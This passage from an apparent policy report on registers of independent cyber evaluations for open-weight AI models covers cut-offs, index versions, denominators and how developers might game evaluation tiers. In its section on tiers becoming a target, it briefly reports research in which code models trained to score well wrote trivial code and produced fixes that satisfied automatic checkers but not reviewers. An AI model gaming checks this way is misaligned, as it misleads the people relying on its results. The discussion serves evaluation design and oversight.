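Eight releases pass the 12-month cut-off, and three of them have a known independent cyber evaluation. The share at Tier 3 is therefore at least 38% (3/8). It could be as high as 100%, because the other five reviews aren't finished. If the four unscored candidates also passed and none had an independent evaluation, the minimum would fall to 25% (3/12).

Under the 6-month cut-off, only Kimi K3.1 Pro and Ergo certainly pass, and neither has a known independent evaluation. The minimum share is 0%, whether or not Mistral Large 4 also passes. Ergo would fail within a week, once its lag exceeded six months.

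The drop from 38% to 0% comes from the stricter cut-off, not from a change in the evidence. The cut-off removes at least five releases, including all three at Tier 3. The remaining releases are mostly new, because an open model near the frontier soon falls behind. A very strict cut-off therefore makes testing look worse, since it selects the releases that testers have had the least time to examine.

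When a total changes between editions of a register, both the list of releases and the evidence may have changed. On 1 September, three of the nine releases were public and passed the 12-month cut-off: GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and the August version of V4 Pro. Two of the three (67%) had independent cyber evaluations. By December the share had fallen to 38%.

If *k* is the number of releases at Tier 3 and *N* the number that pass the cut-off, and no release at Tier 3 has left the list, the change has two parts:

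change in share = (k₁/N₂ − k₁/N₁) + (k₂ − k₁)/N₂

The first part comes from the longer list. With two tested releases out of eight instead of two out of three, the share falls from 67% to 25%, a drop of 41.7 percentage points. The second part comes from new evidence. Outsiders tested GLM-5.3, which adds 12.5 points and brings the share to 37.5%. Testers did more work over the autumn, but developers released models faster than testers published results.

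A small disagreement about dates can affect this comparison. If Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights on 28 August instead of 4 September, the model would already have been on the September list without an independent evaluation, and the September share would be 50%.

### What a report must state

A reader needs the following facts to interpret or recalculate a total.

| Item | Entry for the worked register |
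|---|---|
| Cut-off | At most 12 months behind the best closed model, with six months for comparison |
| Index and edition | Epoch, 1 September; Artificial Analysis v4 and v5; Progress Index, 3 December |
| Unit of counting | The developer's named release, with updated weights as separate entries |
| Risk domain | Cyber |
| Search date | 3 December 2026 |
| Unfinished reviews | 5 of 8: four unreviewed, one under review |
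| Candidates without a score | 4 |
| Revision log | Every change, with its date and cause |

The gap between the best open model and the leader depends on the index edition and on whether a model counts as open before its weights are released. On version 4.3 of the Artificial Analysis index, the gap was 3 points. On version 5, it was 12 points, with Kimi K3.1 Pro at 46 and Claude Opus 5.5 at 58, but Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights were not yet out. GLM-5.3 and V4.1 Flash, the best models that people could download, scored 32, which put them 26 points behind the leader and 4 behind Anthropic's smaller Claude Haiku 5.5. Someone could have reported a gap of 3, 12 or 26 points within the same few days.

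For example, Interconnects lists GLM-5.3 with a September score of 48.6, but the model scored 32 on version 5. Private or held-out questions now make up 60% of the index, which leaves developers less room to tune their models to known tests. But version 5 also gives more weight to practical tasks that a model carries out by itself, as 杨 points out. So the drop doesn't show how much of the earlier score came from tuning.

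The leader also changes quickly. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 took first place with a score of 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models* shows that the index has since moved to version 5.0.1. A report that names the index without a version and a date is almost useless for checking which models passed.

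Different measures can also rank the same two models differently. On Arena, a site where people vote between anonymous answers, Kimi K3 ranked 22nd and K3.1 Pro 27th at the end of November, according to IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026). Their scores were within each other's margin of error, and Arena measures what users prefer rather than what a model can do.

Counting developers instead of releases can change the total for the same set of models. The eight releases that pass the 12-month cut-off come from five developers. Two of them, Moonshot and Z.ai, each have at least one independent cyber evaluation among these releases, so the share of developers with an evaluation is 40%. If DeepSeek also gets credit for the test of its April model, the share rises to 60%.

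The revision log should separate changes in the list from changes in the evidence. CAISI's September report provided new evidence that moved GLM-5.3 from Tier 2 to Tier 3. Adding Ergo in December changed the list, as will the expiry of V4 Pro's August version, due on 5 February 2027. A correction to GLM-5.3's release date would be neither kind of change, but it could alter an old total, so the log should record the old value and the reason for the correction.

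Interconnects lists a new model's adoption score as "pending" and notes that the first score comes seven days after release. But it marks a missing index score with only a dash, which could mean that nobody has tested the model or that nobody has copied the result yet. A register should explain every blank cell, as Interconnects does for adoption scores.

### A misleading headline and its correction

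A journalist with access only to the two percentages might write:

> Independent cyber testing of leading open AI models collapses from 67% to 38% in three months

Both figures are correct under the 12-month rule, but the headline suggests that testers did less. A better version would be:

> Outsiders have tested at least three of eight leading open-weight AI models for cyber risks, up from two of three in September, as new releases outpace testing

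The text below it should give the cut-off and the search date, explain that five reviews are unfinished, and mention the models' ages. Of the five releases without a known evaluation, only the August version of V4 Pro was more than 60 days old. Four releases in total had been out that long, and outsiders had published cyber tests of three of them within 60 days of release.

Reports on the use of AI models have the same problem with denominators. According to UA.News' *Amazon unveils open-weight AI model, Nvidia to expand model lineup*, Chinese laboratories' models produced 75% of the tokens over a recent two-week period on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. American models had more than 90% of the traffic to US and Chinese AI websites in August 2025. The figures cover different dates and kinds of use, and neither alone shows which country's models are more popular.

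### When the tiers become a target

If regulators or customers start to treat Tier 3 as a sign of a responsible release, developers will have a reason to reach it with as little effort as possible. There seem to be no studies of this problem in model trackers, but research on AI-written code offers a parallel. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) reviewed 628 studies of ways to improve such code and found that optimising for one automated measure of quality encourages gaming. Some fixes satisfied the automatic checker but not reviewers, and some models trained to score well wrote trivial code. The paper also compared techniques directly and found that, with the same amount of compute, repeatedly correcting code using a checker's feedback beat a simple alternative only on the number of problems the checker counted.

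For a tracker, the equivalent is a token evaluation. A developer could pay a contractor to run one easy public hacking test and publish the score on the contractor's website, which would be enough for Tier 3. If the developers of all five releases without a known evaluation did this, the share of releases in the worked register with a known evaluation would rise from 38% to 100%, but readers would know little more about what the models can do.

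A tracker could publish the factual fields next to the total, for example "eight of eight independently tested, two of them with weights modified to bring out more ability". This is a better defence than demanding more for Tier 3, such as several tests or a version with its refusals removed, because developers can aim at any fixed minimum and a high one would exclude useful small studies by university groups. Kadam recommends judging a technique by measures it wasn't designed to improve. Similarly, a tracker could choose a few Tier 3 entries at random for each edition and ask an unconnected laboratory to run a different test on them.

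Developers could also choose friendly evaluators. Suppose 30% of competent tests would produce alarming results, and a developer secretly commissions three and allows only the most reassuring one to be published. If the outcomes are independent, all three will be alarming only 2.7% of the time (0.3³). Readers would see a reassuring report for 97% of such models instead of 70%, even though every published result was genuine.

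Medical researchers reduce a similar problem by registering trials before they start. A tracker could let evaluators register planned tests too, and mark a test as overdue if no report appears. Developers that want to hide results won't take part, but it would still be useful to know that a commissioned test wasn't registered. Open weights also limit how much a friendly evaluator can help a developer, since a less friendly one can download the same file and publish a different result.

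Because updated weights need a new entry, a developer might also be tempted to keep the old tier by replacing the weights without changing the model's name. To catch this, the tracker can record a cryptographic hash of the files, which is a short code calculated from their contents. Any change to the files almost certainly changes the code.

Some of this behaviour is harmless. A developer that publishes one modest biology result just to leave Tier 1 still gives readers more information than they had. Gaming becomes a serious problem when people read the tier as a safety rating, or when gaming takes the place of better tests the developer would otherwise have run.

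### Matching the depth of testing to the distance from the frontier

A register can also help developers and outside testers decide how much work a new release needs. Tse and colleagues propose increasing scrutiny with a model's ability relative to the best closed models. Releases well below that level would need only simplified evaluation and self-governance by developers and the open-source community. Those at parity would need standardised evaluation protocols and shared safety guidance. Those that exceed the best closed models would need the most intensive evaluation before release, an outside audit, and continuous monitoring afterwards.

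Tse and colleagues don't define these levels in months or points. A tracker could count a release as "at parity" if it meets the 12-month cut-off and "well below" if it doesn't. By that rule, eight of the nine releases in the worked register would be "at parity", the middle level. A developer whose model was eleven months behind could fairly object that this isn't parity in the usual sense. But unnecessary tests waste only time and money, while nobody can recall weights that turn out to be dangerous. The developer could reduce the burden by running the full protocol only in the domains where the model is strongest.

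Comparison with the closed frontier is also a poor guide to which releases need the highest level. As long as open models trail closed ones, no open release would qualify, even if it gave attackers far more help than any earlier one. GLM-5.3, which led the open-weight models in cyber, would not have qualified. The marginal-risk reasoning that Tse and colleagues accept suggests also giving the highest level to any release likely to lead all other open-weight models in a risk domain. A developer can estimate this before release by running the tests behind the register's domain scores.

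The scheme also needs a fixed capability threshold, so that a model that meets it can't qualify for the lightest scrutiny, however far ahead closed models are. Without one, a new release with the abilities of April's V4 Pro would qualify just because closed models had improved. The threshold could be, for example, the ability to complete an attack on AISI's simulated company network, as Kimi K3 did once.

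Under the framework, developers should also repeat the affected evaluations after any material change in training data, later training, architecture, tool use or agent abilities, or the way they release the model. GLM-5.3 would have needed new tests even though Z.ai built it by training GLM-5.2 further. A model would also need new tests if it moved from a company's servers to public download, as Kimi K3 did after its July assessment. A tracker can use this list of changes to decide which new versions to review first.

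Developers can ignore these recommendations. In August, The Next Web reported that the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing the cyber risks of certain closed frontier models did not appear to cover open ones. Outside testers will therefore often have to decide for themselves which open-weight releases deserve the most work. A register that shows each model's distance from the frontier next to its missing evaluations would help them choose.
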